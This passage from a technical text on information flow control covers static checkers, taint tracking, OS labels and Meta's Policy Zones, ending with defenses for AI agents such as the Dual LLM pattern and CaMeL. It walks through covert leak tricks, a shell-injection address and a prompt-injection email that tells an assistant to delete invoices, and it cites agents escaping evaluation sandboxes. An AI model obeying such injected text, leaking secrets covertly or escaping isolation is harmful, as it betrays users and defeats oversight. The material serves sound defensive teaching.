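| Implicit flow, no exception involved | 46 | 14 |
| Possible null pointer | 475 | 455 |
| Possible array index out of bounds | 233 | 204 |
| Other unchecked exceptions | 49 | 47 |

Implicit flows caused all the false alarms, but also 145 of the 162 real leaks. A tool that followed only explicit flows would have raised no false alarms and missed 89% of the real leaks. King and colleagues counted a leak as real if any information got out, and did not judge how serious it was. In the DES encryption code, for instance, the size of the output depends on the size of the secret input.

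Exceptions cause so many alarms because an exception is a branch that the programmer did not write. Suppose that `send`, on line 5 of the accepted version of the invoice fragment, can fail and stop the program. Line 6 then runs only if nothing went wrong inside the branch, so a missing log line shows that the customer owed money. The checker has to keep *pc* at {cust} for line 6, so it now rejects this version. Almost any line of Java can throw an exception if a variable is null or an index is out of range, and proving that it cannot is often hard. One login routine creates an array whose size is three quarters of a number it receives. The only caller passes the length of another array, so the size can never be negative, but the checker still has to allow for a crash.

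Jif programmers get around this with empty exception handlers. King and colleagues counted 568 such handlers in Civitas, and in 429 of them the programmer had named the exception `imposs`, for impossible.

They suggested reporting explicit flows first, then implicit flows through ordinary branches, and exceptions last, and letting programmers mark code they have checked in some other way. This is sensible when the programmers are trying not to leak anything, as they were in these libraries. When the programmer is hostile, the alarms about exceptions are necessary, because an attacker can cause an exception on purpose. Denning and Denning gave an example in 1977, in which a program keeps adding a secret number *x* to a running total and writes the number of additions so far to a public file. The program stops when the total exceeds the largest number the machine can store. Dividing that largest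 number by the last count in the file gives approximately *x*. Their basic rules certify this program, so they proposed switching off all such interruptions except those for which the program declares a handler, and checking each handler like a branch.

How much the false alarms matter also depends on who has to deal with them. IFT refers branches on sensitive data to an auditor, so each false alarm takes up the auditor's time. Jif and Cocoon refuse to compile the program, so its author has to rewrite it. Adding an empty exception handler is a safe rewrite even if the programmer is wrong about `imposs`, because the program continues after the handler whether or not the exception occurred. If a language model wrote the code, it can also do the rewriting.

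Cocoon does something similar automatically. If a secret block crashes, code generated by Cocoon catches the crash and substitutes a default value. The crash then reveals nothing, but a bug in the invoice calculation could produce a zero instead of stopping the program.

### When to check statically, and what defeats it

Static checking is the right choice when the source code is available, the labels are known in advance, and someone is willing to rewrite whatever the checker rejects. The invoice service meets all three conditions, since it has three tags and two sinks, and the company can have its code rewritten at little cost. An email assistant needs labels at run time because its recipients change with every message. A static check also lets the company refuse a hostile program before it touches any secret.

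The guarantee covers only what the checker can analyze, and three common language features can take code outside it:

- With **reflection**, a program selects a function by a name that it may compute while running, so the text does not show which function it calls. IFT supports reflection in Java. A checker that cannot narrow down the possible targets has to reject the call or assume the worst about it.
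- **Native code** is machine code that a program in another language calls directly. It can read and write memory without regard to types or labels. Rust's `unsafe` blocks allow much the same. Lamba and colleagues count every `unsafe` operation in the application as trusted code that someone has to audit, and Adam and colleagues claim a complete dependence graph only for programs that use no unsafe features.
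- **Code generated at run time** does not exist when the checker runs. The program may download it or assemble it from strings.

An adversary who could replace one line of the invoice service would use one of these three features, so a reviewer can skip the untrusted lines only if the checker rejects all three features there or handles them soundly. The code that runs must also be the code that passed the check. The app store that Ernst and colleagues propose compiles the source code it has checked and signs the result, so a developer cannot submit one program for checking and distribute another.

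If a program needs such code, the code has to be contained while it runs. *Sesame* (Dak Albab, Agvanian and colleagues, 2024) combines static analysis with sandboxing for the parts of a web application that work on protected data. Brown University's summary of the project, *Can software offer better data privacy by construction?*, lists human code review as a third safeguard for those parts.

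## Tracking flows while the code runs

A run-time tracker attaches labels to a program's values and updates them with every operation. Because it follows the code that runs, it can handle reflection and code generated at run time, although native code can escape it. Its weakness is that it observes only the branches taken in a single run.

### Marking, propagating and checking

Taint tracking, the simplest form of run-time tracking, marks data at the source, passes the mark on with each operation, and checks for it at the sink. The scripting language Perl has included a version since at least 1989. Perl's taint mode, which protects integrity, switches on when a program runs with another user's privileges or with the option `-T`. It marks command-line arguments, environment variables and everything the program reads from files.

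Suppose the invoice service used a Perl script to email invoices:

```
1  $email = <STDIN>;                     # marked
2  $cmd   = "send_invoice " . $email;    # marked
3  system $cmd;                          # Perl stops the program
```

A customer could type `ada@example.com; rm -r records` as an address. The shell, the program that carries out typed commands, would treat the semicolon as the end of one command and then delete the records. Perl prevents this by stopping at line 3 with an "Insecure dependency" error. It does the same wherever marked data reaches a command that starts a shell or changes files, directories or processes. The `print` command does not check for marks, so taint mode does not stop secrets from leaking.

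To remove a mark, the programmer matches the data against a pattern and keeps the part that matched. A pattern that allows only letters, digits and a few characters such as `@` would reject the customer's semicolon. Removing the mark is an endorsement, but Perl does not check whether the pattern is safe, so `.+`, which matches almost any text, also removes it. Perl's documentation says tainting is meant "to prevent stupid mistakes, not to remove the need for thought".

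Marks also disappear at branches. If a program sets a variable to one of two fixed strings depending on marked input, Perl leaves the variable unmarked. That is reasonable when the programmer is honest, because an outsider can choose between the two strings but cannot write either. Perl's documentation recommends taint checks to programmers who trust themselves but not their users, and distinguishes this from running a program whose author may be malicious.

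### TaintDroid

TaintDroid, a modified version of Android, applied taint tracking to confidentiality (Enck, Gilbert and colleagues, 2014). It marks data such as locations and phone numbers, follows the marks through apps, and records any marked data that an app sends over the network and where it was sent. It reports these flows but does not block them.

TaintDroid stores a 32-bit tag next to each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data. Android apps ran in an interpreter, which executes a program instruction by instruction, so Enck and colleagues could add a propagation rule to each instruction. The main rules are:

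| Operation | Tag on the result |
|---|---|
| `x := 5` | none |
| `x := y` | the tag of `y` |
| `x := y + z` | the tags of `y` and `z` combined |
| `a[i] := x` | the array `a` keeps its tag and adds the tag of `x` |
| `x := a[i]` | the tags of the array and of the index `i` combined |
| `x := compare(y, z)` | none |

Each array has only one tag, which saves memory. But if an app stores a public value in the same array as a secret one, the public value comes back tagged as secret. The index also needs a tag because programs often convert text with lookup tables. To turn a secret "a" into "A", a program uses the "a" as an index into a table of public capital letters, so only the index is tagged as secret.

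The index rule also catches one version of the "retry" loop from the invoice service. If `b` is a bit of the payment key, the loop could choose its log message from a table:

```
words := ["ok", "retry"]
append(status_log, words[b])
```

The word from the table inherits the tag of `b`, so TaintDroid would detect the leak. If the program uses `if b = 1 then append(status_log, "retry")` instead, the logged word is a constant with no tag, and TaintDroid would miss the leak of the same information. The rule for comparisons leaves another gap, because the result of comparing two secret numbers has no tag.

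Outside the interpreter, TaintDroid tracks data less precisely. It originally kept one tag for each message between apps, and it keeps one for each file. It does not track data inside Android's native libraries, but usually gives a library function's result the combined tags of its arguments. It blocks native libraries supplied by apps. In 2010, fewer than 5% of the popular free apps that Enck and colleagues scanned included such a library.

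The 2010 TaintDroid study tested 30 apps, chosen at random from 358 popular ones that could use the internet and at least one of location, camera and microphone. Fifteen sent the user's location to advertising or analytics servers without consent. Two sent the phone number and the SIM card's identifiers to their own servers without telling the user, and one of these did so every time the phone started. Four of the fifteen sent the location in a binary format, which a search of the network traffic for coordinates would have missed.

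TaintDroid could not distinguish acceptable flows from unacceptable ones. It also flagged 37 clearly legitimate transmissions, such as sending a location to download a map. The researchers had to judge from each app's screens and terms whether the user had agreed to the transmission.

In 2012 the testers looked for updated versions of the same apps. Twenty still existed, but two of those would not run because they needed their own native libraries. Of the fifteen apps that had sent locations to advertisers or analytics firms, eight remained, and three of those were still sending them. The other five may have stopped, or the testers may not have triggered the code that sends locations. The tool can't distinguish between these possibilities because it reports only what it observes.

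Tracking was fast enough for everyday use. On a processor-intensive benchmark, it reduced speed by 18% when Android only interpreted apps, and by 32% when Android also compiled frequently used code as it ran. The compiler sped up everything except the tracking, so tracking took a larger share of the time. The 2010 conference version of *TaintDroid* had reported 14%. Users would hardly notice the slowdown, since setting up a phone call took less than 30 milliseconds longer. Older trackers that emulated a whole computer and followed every machine instruction ran 2 to 20 times slower, in addition to the slowdown from emulation.

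Tagging did not work well for some kinds of data. The number that identifies a mobile subscriber begins with country and network codes, which Android uses as settings in many unrelated messages. Tagging the number soon caused a lot of harmless data to be tagged too, so Enck and colleagues turned off tracking of that number for their study.

### Explicit secrecy

Taint tracking clearly does not enforce noninterference, since it misses the "retry" loop. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues, in *Explicit Secrecy*, define what it can guarantee instead. Take any run of a program, finished or not, and keep only the steps that changed the memory or produced output. Leave out the decisions that led to those steps. What remains is a program *g* with no branches. If the run started with public inputs *p* and secret inputs *s₁*, explicit secrecy requires that

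L_g(p, s₁) = L_g(p, s₂)  for all s₂

where L_g is what a public observer sees when *g* runs in place of the original program. Unlike noninterference, explicit secrecy fixes the path and asks only whether the data moving along it reveals anything.

This program shows the difference:

```
if owed = 0 then x := 1 else x := 2
append(status_log, x)
```

When Ada owes nothing, *g* is `x := 1; append(status_log, x)`, which logs 1 whatever the value of `owed`. When she owes money, *g* logs 2 whatever the value of `owed`. Both versions of *g* pass, so the program satisfies explicit secrecy, but it violates noninterference because the log reveals whether Ada is in debt.

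A program can also fail the other way round:

```
if owed = 0 then append(status_log, owed)
else append(status_log, 0)
```

This program logs 0 for every customer, so it satisfies noninterference. But when `owed` is 0, *g* is `append(status_log, owed)`, which would reveal the amount if it ran with any other value. The program therefore violates explicit secrecy, and a taint tracker flags the log line even though it reveals nothing. Neither property implies the other, but explicit secrecy protects much less against someone who wants to leak secrets.

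The definition depends on what counts as a decision. Many languages have an expression that selects one of two values according to a condition. Perl treats it as a branch and drops the condition's mark, but a language designer could equally treat it as a computation, whose result would need that mark. Schoepe and colleagues leave the choice to whoever applies the definition. They prove that the core mechanisms of several popular trackers satisfy the definition, including one for a simple subset of languages like Perl and Ruby. Full Perl has exceptions that violate it. For example, text loses its mark when a program uses it as a key in a lookup table, even though the program has copied the text directly.

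Costa and colleagues chose the weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, for their AI agent system FIDES because noninterference would have blocked nearly every publicly visible action after the agent read a secret.

### The branch that does not run

To cover implicit flows, a tracker can maintain a program-counter label like the one in a static checker. While the program is inside a branch that depends on the key, everything it assigns or writes gets the tag *key*. That stops the "retry" loop, but not this program, in which `b` is again one bit of the key, now either true or false:

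```
1  x := true
2  y := true
3  if b then x := false
4  if x then y := false
5  append(status_log, y)
```

The table gives the value and label of each variable after each line:

| After line | `x` when `b` is true | `y` when `b` is true | `x` when `b` is false | `y` when `b` is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | true, { } | true, { } | true, { } | true, { } |
| 3 | false, {key} | true, { } | true, { } | true, { } |
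| 4 | false, {key} | true, { } | true, { } | false, { } |
| 5 | | logs true | | logs false |

The program logs the value of `b`, yet `y` has the label { } whether `b` is true or false. When `b` is true, the tracker marks `x` at line 3. Line 4 would pass that mark to `y`, but `x` is false, so the assignment never runs. When `b` is false, line 3 assigns nothing and `x` keeps its public label, so the tracker treats line 4 as a branch on public data. Repeating these lines for each bit of the key would publish the whole key.

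A tracker that follows only the statements a program executes cannot mark a variable because of an assignment the program skipped. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) trace the trick that exploits this to Fenton and its usual form to Denning. They found the same leak in CaMeL, a recent system for protecting AI agents.

A static checker catches the leak because it gives `x` the same label in every run. If that label is { }, line 3 is illegal. If it is {key}, then `y` must also be labeled {key}, and line 5 is illegal.

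### Stopping the program at a risky assignment

One fix, called no-sensitive-upgrade, stops the program when code inside a secret branch tries to assign to a public variable. In the example, the run with `b` true stops at line 3, before the mark on `x` can differ from its mark in the other run. The run with `b` false continues and logs "false". Someone who notices that the program stopped can still infer that `b` was true. This is a leak through termination, but the stopped program cannot send the next bit.

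The rule also stops harmless programs. Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld, in *We are Family*, give the example of an app that copies the user's location into a temporary variable if the location lies within a certain area:

```
if MIN ≤ loc and loc ≤ MAX then tmp := loc
```

No-sensitive-upgrade stops the app even if `tmp` never leaves the phone, because the app assigns to a public variable in a branch that depends on the location. A more lenient rule, permissive upgrade, allows the assignment and stops the app only if it later branches on `tmp`, but this rule also stops some programs that leak nothing.

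Balliu and colleagues propose to avoid this by analyzing the program before it runs. In their design, an app store rewrites each app so that its implicit flows become explicit. Line 3 of the example would then set `x` to a value that depends formally on `b`, whichever way the branch goes, so `x` would carry the tag *key* in both runs. An ordinary taint tracker on the user's phone could then track these explicit flows. They tried this with a step-counting app on TaintDroid.

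The store can do less rewriting for apps it trusts. Balliu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of flow. In the first, a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret and later outputs that variable. In the second, the absence of a change reveals the secret. Tracking only the first kind catches the log line about Ada's debt and produces fewer false alarms. It misses the leak in the five-line program above, but an honest programmer is unlikely to write such a program.

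### One label for the whole computation

LIO, a library for the language Haskell by Stefan and colleagues, takes a blunter approach. Instead of working out which variables a secret has influenced, it keeps a single *current label* for the whole computation. This label covers everything the computation has read so far. A second label, the *clearance*, limits how high the current label may rise. Parker and colleagues, who built their web framework on LIO, describe its rules, which look like this in the notation of tags:

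```
unlabel v         current becomes current ∪ L(v),
                  allowed if the result ⊆ clearance

label v as l      allowed if current ⊆ l

write to c        allowed if current ⊆ L(c)
```

Secret values come in a wrapper, and `unlabel` opens it. If an operation breaks a rule, LIO raises an exception. Suppose that the invoice service runs under LIO with a clearance of {cust, key}, and that its code makes these requests in order:

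| Request | Current label before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| unlabel the payment key, {key} | { } | allowed, current label becomes {key} |
| unlabel the amount owed, {cust} | {key} | allowed, current label becomes {cust, key} |
| send a payment request to the provider, {cust, key} | {cust, key} | allowed |
| unlabel the customer's address, {cust, addr} | {cust, key} | refused, because the clearance lacks *addr* |
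| append "customer done" to the status log, { } | {cust, key} | refused, because the log accepts no tags |

Each refusal raises an exception, so the service would have to catch the first one to reach the last request.

LIO stops the five-line leak whichever branches the program takes. To test `b`, the program must first unlabel it, which raises the current label to {key}. The label stays at {key} after the branch ends, so LIO blocks line 5's write to the log in both runs.

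The last row of the table shows the drawback of this approach. The static checker accepted the same "customer done" line because it came after the branch and its text was a constant. LIO rejects it because the computation has already read two secrets. The programmer can write the log line before reading the secrets, or put the code that handles secrets in a separate block. When such a block finishes, LIO restores the current label to its earlier value and keeps the block's result in a wrapper.

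The clearance works like least privilege inside the program. A computation that is not allowed to read the addresses cannot leak them by any route, including a covert channel that LIO does not monitor. This is a good reason to set the clearance as low as the job allows, even when the rules on writes would block the obvious leaks.

LIO uses the type system to stop hostile code from bypassing the library, as does the Idris library of Gregersen and colleagues. LIO can require untrusted code to have a type that permits effects only through LIO's checked operations.

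Parker and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof that a model of LIO and their extension of it to databases satisfy noninterference. The proof does not cover leaks through termination. While working on it, they found two bugs in their original rules that leaked information. The checks on database queries were themselves a source of leaks, because the decision to allow or reject a query can reveal secret data that the check examined. On their contest website, queries were 2% to 21% slower with the framework than with handwritten checks.

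### Which kind of tracking suits which code

A common rule of thumb is that taint tracking is enough for careless code, while code that may be hostile also needs protection against implicit flows. The second half is right, because any language model could write the "retry" loop. Enck and colleagues argue that an app reveals its malicious intent when it uses implicit flows to evade detection, so static analysis might catch it. But honest programs also branch on secrets all the time. The invoice service has to check whether a customer owes anything before charging them, so a branch on `owed` is weak evidence of malicious intent.

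Trusted code can also leak secrets through implicit flows, which made up most of the real leaks that King and colleagues found in well-meant login and cryptography code. Such leaks usually reveal less than a debugging line that logs a whole customer record, which taint tracking would catch. But if a single fact is sensitive, such as whether a patient tested positive for a disease, even trusted code needs a tracker that covers branches.

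It also matters whether the attacker controls the code or only its input. Perl's taint mode is designed to defend against attackers who control only the input. They can influence which branches a program takes, but only someone who can write the code can add a loop that leaks a key piece by piece.

A taint tracker would be worth running on the invoice service to find mistakes. Someone would still have to read every line that can see the key and affect the log, because an adversary who replaced one line that handles the key could insert the "retry" loop and publish the key without setting off an alarm. To leave those lines unread, the company needs a static checker or a run-time system such as LIO that also accounts for flows through branches.

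## Enforcing flows between processes and services, together with a sandbox

An operating system can enforce a flow policy without looking inside the program. It gives each process (a running program with its own memory) a single label, and treats everything the process writes as if it depended on everything the process has read. The system therefore blocks the "retry" loop at the write to the log, just as it blocks copying the key outright. Reflection, native code and code generated at run time can defeat a checker that works inside the language, but they don't affect enforcement at the process level.

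### The rule for messages

Flume, which Krohn, Yip and colleagues (2007), in *Information Flow Control for Standard OS Abstractions*, built on top of Linux, gives every process *p* two sets of tags. The secrecy tags, S_p, record which kinds of secret the process may have seen. An integrity tag in I_p means that someone has vouched for everything the process has taken in. Process *p* may send a message to process *q* only if

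S_p ⊆ S_q and I_q ⊆ I_p

A message is allowed only if the receiver has all of the sender's secrecy tags and the sender has all of the receiver's integrity tags. A file is treated as a process whose labels never change, so reading a file counts as receiving a message from it. The network, the printer and the user's terminal have no tags, so an ordinary process with any secrecy tag cannot write to them.

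A process can ask to change its own label. Each tag *t* has two permissions, *t+* to add the tag and *t−* to remove it. Any process may create a tag, and it then holds both permissions and decides who else gets them. To protect a secret, it usually gives *t+* to everyone and keeps *t−*. Any program can then read the secret, but only a program with *t−* can declassify it. Withholding *t+* as well limits who can read the secret, much as LIO's clearance does. For integrity, anyone may remove the tag, but only a certifier may add it, which is called endorsement.

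Suppose Bob downloads a text editor that might post his files on a website. His files have the secrecy tag *b*. To open one, the editor must add *b* to its own label, and from then on it can write only to files and processes that also have *b*. It cannot remove the tag or reach the network. Bob's shell, the program that runs his commands, holds *b−* and passes the editor's output to his screen. Bob has to trust the shell, but nobody has to read the code of the editor or its libraries.

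A process with permission to add and remove a tag could remove it, send a message and add it back. Flume's model lets the process send the message without doing so, but then every message it sends could declassify something by accident. Flume therefore requires the process to mark each connection it will use for declassification, and applies the ordinary rule to its other connections.

### Why a process has to ask

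In Asbestos, an earlier system, a process that receives a secret message automatically gets the sender's tags, which is convenient but can leak information. Each process also has a second label that limits which tags it will accept, and raising that limit takes special permission (Efstathopoulos, Krohn and colleagues, *Labels and Event Processes in the Asbestos Operating System*, 2005).

Say a process knows a secret bit and has a helper with no tags. If the bit is 1, the process sends the helper a message, which gives the helper a tag. If the bit is 0, it does nothing. The helper then tries to write "hello" to a public log. The write fails if the helper has the tag, so "hello" appears only when the bit is 0. This is the five-line leak from the previous section, with processes in place of variables.

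HiStar, an operating system designed from scratch, closes this leak by letting a label change only when its holder requests it (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and colleagues, 2011, *Making Information Flow Explicit in HiStar*). Flume adopted the same rule. If the helper has not asked for the tag, the secret message never arrives and "hello" appears whatever the bit is. If it has asked, "hello" never appears. In *Noninterference for a Practical DIFC-Based Operating System*, Krohn and Tromer compare Flume with Asbestos and argue that Asbestos's susceptibility to this leak is inherent in its design.

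Flume also drops forbidden messages silently, because an error notice would reveal information about the receiver's label to the sender. Many ordinary operating system features can leak information too. Linux numbers processes in sequence, so one program can signal another by using up numbers. Flume assigns random numbers instead. HiStar does not record when a file was last read, because a program could send a signal by reading it. Neither system prevents leaks through timing or processor load.

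### How much code has to be trusted

| System | Trusted code, apart from programs that declassify | Published cost |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | its kernel and system services such as the network server | about 1.5 pages of memory per web user |
| HiStar | its kernel, about 20,000 lines including drivers | "reasonable" performance for Unix applications |
| Flume | about 21,500 lines, plus Linux itself | 43% lower throughput reading a wiki, 34% lower writing to it |

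HiStar has no all-powerful administrator account, and even its Unix-compatible file system runs as untrusted code. Flume runs on an existing operating system, so it benefits from that system's drivers and updates, but a Linux flaw that gives an attacker administrator rights defeats it. Flume's own 21,500 lines are therefore the smaller part of the code a user has to trust.

Virus scanners show why this is useful. A scanner reads every private file and needs updates at short notice, so a user has to choose between an outdated scanner and one that nobody has audited. Zeldovich and colleagues confined ClamAV, a scanner of over 40,000 lines, with a 110-line program called `wrap`. The scanner takes on the tag of the user's files, and only `wrap` can remove that tag, to show the results on the user's terminal. If `wrap` is correct, the scanner cannot leak the files, whatever its code does. But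 it would be hard to safely make public even whether the user has an infected file, because a hostile scanner could make that one bit depend on anything it had read.

They also divided a web server into processes that mostly do not depend on one another for security. The network, encryption and application code totals about 1.37 million lines. Four small programs that start the other processes, check passwords, handle requests and protect the server's private key total about 5,500. Hostile application code cannot send one user's data to another user's browser, but it can still corrupt the data of the user it is serving. A flaw in the 310-line program that starts the other processes could expose passwords, so that program needs careful review.

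Flume's main test was MoinMoin, a wiki with 91,000 lines of Python. The original wiki checks read permission in 41 places and write permission in 19, and a programmer could easily forget a check. Krohn and colleagues moved the policy into a new module of about 1,000 lines, which starts the wiki code for each request with the tags of the logged-in user. They changed about 1,000 lines of the wiki and did not have to understand the rest. Two known bugs that bypass permission checks remained in the code but no longer revealed private pages. The port also exposed an unreported leak, in which a user could confirm that a secret page called *ReasonsToFireBob* existed by trying to create a page with the same name.

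### The price of one label per process

The 43% slowdown came mostly from Flume's implementation, which sends many system calls through a separate monitoring process. The loss of precision is harder to fix. After the wiki code reads a private page, Flume treats everything the code writes as private. Hit counters, search indexing and translation stopped working because they wrote to files shared between users. Restoring them would require additional trusted programs.

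If a server process reads Ada's data and then Ben's, it has both tags and can't reply to either user. Starting a process for each user solves this but takes memory. Asbestos lets one process keep a separate label and separate private memory pages for each user, and the kernel switches between them as messages arrive. The kernel record this adds for each user takes 44 bytes, compared with 320 for the smallest full process.

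The invoice service would also need restructuring. As under LIO, it could no longer write "customer done" to the status log after reading a customer record. Names and addresses would need separate files because each file has only one label. A process that reads customers' typed comments loses its integrity tag, so a different process would have to calculate the amounts. The provider is outside the system and has no tags, so a small trusted gateway would have to remove *cust* and *key* from each payment request and forward it.

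The gateway could also write "412 invoices sent" to the log, because it can count the requests itself instead of relying on a number from the unread code.

*Laminar* (2009) describes a system that uses one set of labels for both files and the data structures inside a program. It argues for combining the levels because labels in the language do not protect files and sockets, while labels in the operating system are inefficient for tracking data inside a program. For the invoice service, a company might use process labels for the unread code as a whole and add a checker only where it needs finer distinctions, since each checker is more code it has to trust.

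### Which attacks a sandbox stops and which need flow rules

Like Denning's rules, flow rules between processes need a sandbox. Flume blocks most direct system calls from a confined process and carries out the permitted ones for it. If this isolation fails, the labels no longer protect anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites an incident in which AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations bypassed their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

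Least privilege also determines which secrets are at risk. The table assumes that the unread invoice code can read both the customer records and the payment key, and that the gateway forwards every request it receives.

| What the unread code does | Sandbox with least privilege | Flow rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the payroll file | stops it | may allow the read, but control where the contents go |
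| Contacts an unknown host | stops it | stop it once the code has read a secret |
| Writes the key to the status log | allows it | stop it |
| Puts the key in the reference field of a payment request | allows it | allow it |
| Charges Ada twice | allows it | allow it |
| Signals the key by varying the load on the processor | allows it | allow it |

The first two attacks are reasons to keep the sandbox strict even when the flow rules work. The secrecy rule lets code that has read nothing secret contact any host, so the code could fetch an attacker's instructions before opening the customer records.

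Putting the key in the reference field gets past both mechanisms because the provider is allowed to receive the key. The key could then leak, since a reference might be printed on a customer's card statement. The best fix is to make the gateway a protected subsystem that holds the key and adds it to each request. The gateway should also accept only an amount and an invoice number, so the unread code has no free text to hide anything in. Neither change needs a new tag.

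*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classified eleven attacks on AI agents by the security principles they violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, and six or seven also violated least privilege (the paper's table and text give different counts). The paper selected these attacks to argue for system-level defenses, so the proportions are weak evidence about attacks in general, but they are consistent with the table above.

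### Hails and untrusted web applications

Sites such as Facebook let outside developers build apps that use users' data. Users have to guess what an app will do with their data before they share it. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that popular Facebook apps, including the game FarmVille, were sending users' account identifiers to dozens of advertisers and tracking companies.

Hails, a web framework by Giffin, Levy and colleagues (2012), runs such apps on the site's own servers. An app can read private data, but doing so restricts where it can send data afterwards. If only Ada's friends may see her email address, an app that reads the address can then send data only to those friends. Hails tracks these restrictions with a current label for each thread, much as LIO does. The user who made the request determines the clearance, so an app cannot read data that it could never send back to that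 user. When an app needs an ordinary program, such as a tool that analyzes source code, Hails runs the program in a sandbox where it can communicate only with the app that called it.

Each database has a component that contains the data model and the policy. The apps that handle requests and draw pages can reach the data only through this component. A reviewer has to read the component, because it can contain arbitrary code and has its own privileges over the data, but doesn't have to read the apps.

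Giffin and colleagues used Hails to build GitStar, a public site for sharing code. Users could choose a code viewer for its features without having to decide whether they trusted its author. Several outside developers wrote apps for the site, and their experience suggested that the restrictions did not hinder development, though Giffin and colleagues call the sample small.

A Hails policy can also name an outside website as a permitted reader. If the policy lets Google Maps read Ada's mailing address, an app can fetch a map of her street and show it to her. Hails cannot track the address once it reaches Google.

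### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta's flow control system, Policy Zones, operates on a much larger scale. Meta built it when auditing data stores one by one became too laborious. By Meta's own figures, published in 2025, the system controls access to millions of datasets in the company's data warehouse and checks tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of different queries.

The labels apply to whole datasets, the logging code and message queues that feed them, AI training jobs, and the models those jobs produce. One label, `MESSAGING_DATA`, covers information such as when a message was delivered. An engineer might write a daily job that reads this data and stores the number of messages each user sent. Most such jobs are written in SQL, a database language whose queries name the tables they read and write. A parser extracts those names, and a policy service checks that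 the output table has the labels of the inputs and that the job's purpose is allowed. The service then issues a signed token, which the warehouse checks before releasing any data.

If the output table lacks a label, the system adds it when the engineer's intention is clear. Otherwise the engineer gets an error message with suggested fixes, which Meta generates partly with AI.

Turning on a new label in a running warehouse could break thousands of jobs at once, so a tool first simulates enforcement to find the flows that would fail. Meta says it "suspends" these flows and that engineers then work through the list. This presumably means suspending enforcement rather than stopping the jobs, since the stated aim is to avoid breaking production. If so, the policy is not fully enforced until the list is empty, and a reviewer should ask to see the list as well as the policy.

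Meta gives no figure for the staff time all this takes. It says its tools made wide deployment possible, but that resolving the errors can be "quite tricky at times".

The first version of Meta's policy language could express intricate rules, and engineers found it very hard to understand why the system had blocked a flow. Meta replaced it with flat, readable labels and moved the fine distinctions into a separate process for approving exceptions. Someone now has to review the exceptions as well as the policy, because they contain some of the rules that used to be in it.

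The system works best where a query declares its inputs and outputs. Meta calls jobs that run general-purpose code "opaque operators". It tries to match each of these jobs' reads with its later writes, and still keeps the data in separate silos where it can't yet track the dependencies. The invoice service, with its 20,000 lines of general-purpose code, would be an opaque operator.

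## Separating an agent's instructions from the data it reads

A checker can follow the branches and variables in the invoice service's 20,000 lines, but a language model is harder to track because any word it writes may depend on any word it has read. Costa and colleagues therefore give a model's reply the join of the labels on everything in its input.

The problem is most serious in AI agents, programs that let a language model act through tools. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which fetch data such as emails and files, from execution tools, which change something, for example by sending an email or running a command. An agent usually works in a loop. It sends the model the conversation so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. The model either answers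 or requests another tool call. If it requests a call, the agent makes it, adds the result to the conversation and sends it all back to the model.

Prompt injection works because the model receives its instructions and the data it reads as one text. If a user asks for a summary of her recent emails and one of them contains an instruction to forward her mailbox to a stranger, the model may obey it. Developers can train a model to ignore such text or use a second model to detect it, but Garby and colleagues object that attackers respond to every detector with a new way to evade it, and that none offers a guarantee.

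The simplest form of flow control gives the whole conversation one label, much like LIO's current label. Once the agent has read an email from a stranger, the conversation is untrusted, and so is every tool call the model requests afterwards. If only trusted calls may send email, the attack fails, but the agent also can't email the summary to the user's manager, even if the user asked it to.

### Two models instead of one

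*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design for an assistant that could add the action items from an email to a to-do list, but would not obey an email telling it to delete all the user's emails. The design uses two language models. A privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted data. A quarantined model reads that data and returns values, but has no tools. The program around them stores those values in variables, so the privileged model can request that a summary be emailed to a manager without seeing the summary's text.

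This separation prevents a hostile email from choosing the agent's actions, but the email can still corrupt the data those actions use. If the quarantined model's job is to find a delivery address in an email, an attacker can write the email so that the model returns the attacker's address. The privileged model would then pass that address to the email tool without reading it.

### CaMeL: writing the program before reading the email

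CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, adds flow control to the two models. The privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request alone, and an interpreter for a restricted form of Python runs it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) explains that every value carries a record of where it came from and who may have it. The interpreter checks a policy before each tool call. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes these policies as Python functions that inspect the call and its arguments, then allow or deny it and give a reason.

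Suppose a clerk at the invoice company tells such an agent, "Ada has emailed to ask for a copy of an invoice. Send it to her." The privileged model might write this program:

```
1  email   := last_email(from = "Ada")
2  number  := quarantined("Which invoice does this ask for?", email, integer)
3  invoice := read_invoice(number)
4  to      := address_on_file("Ada")
5  send_email(to, invoice)
```

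Someone has broken into Ada's mailbox and emailed the clerk to ask for invoice 1207, which belongs to Ben. The email also contains an instruction for the assistant to delete all other invoices. The policy for `send_email` requires that the recipient's address come from a trusted source and that the recipient be allowed to read the attachment.

| Line | What happens | Where the value came from | Who may read it |
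|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter fetches the email. Neither model has read it yet. | Ada's mailbox, untrusted | billing, Ada |
| 2 | The quarantined model reads the email. It may want to obey, but it has no tools and can return only a whole number. It returns 1207. | Ada's mailbox, untrusted | billing, Ada |
| 3 | The interpreter reads invoice 1207. | the invoice records and Ada's mailbox, untrusted | billing |
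| 4 | The interpreter looks up Ada's address. | the customer records, trusted | billing, Ada |
| 5 | The policy function finds that Ada is not a permitted reader of the invoice, and denies the call. | | |

The instruction to delete invoices fails because the program contains no line that deletes anything, and the privileged model never receives the email that might have led it to add one. The request for Ben's invoice does lead the program to select that invoice. However, only Ben and the billing department may read the invoice, and only Ada and the billing department may read the email that selected it, so only the billing department may read the combined value. When a call violates a policy, CaMeL can block it or ask the user to confirm it, according to the technology news site TechSpot.

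An honest request can fail in the same way. If Ada emails to ask for her invoice at a new address, a program that takes that address from her email will break the rule about trusted addresses, so the interpreter will block the invoice.

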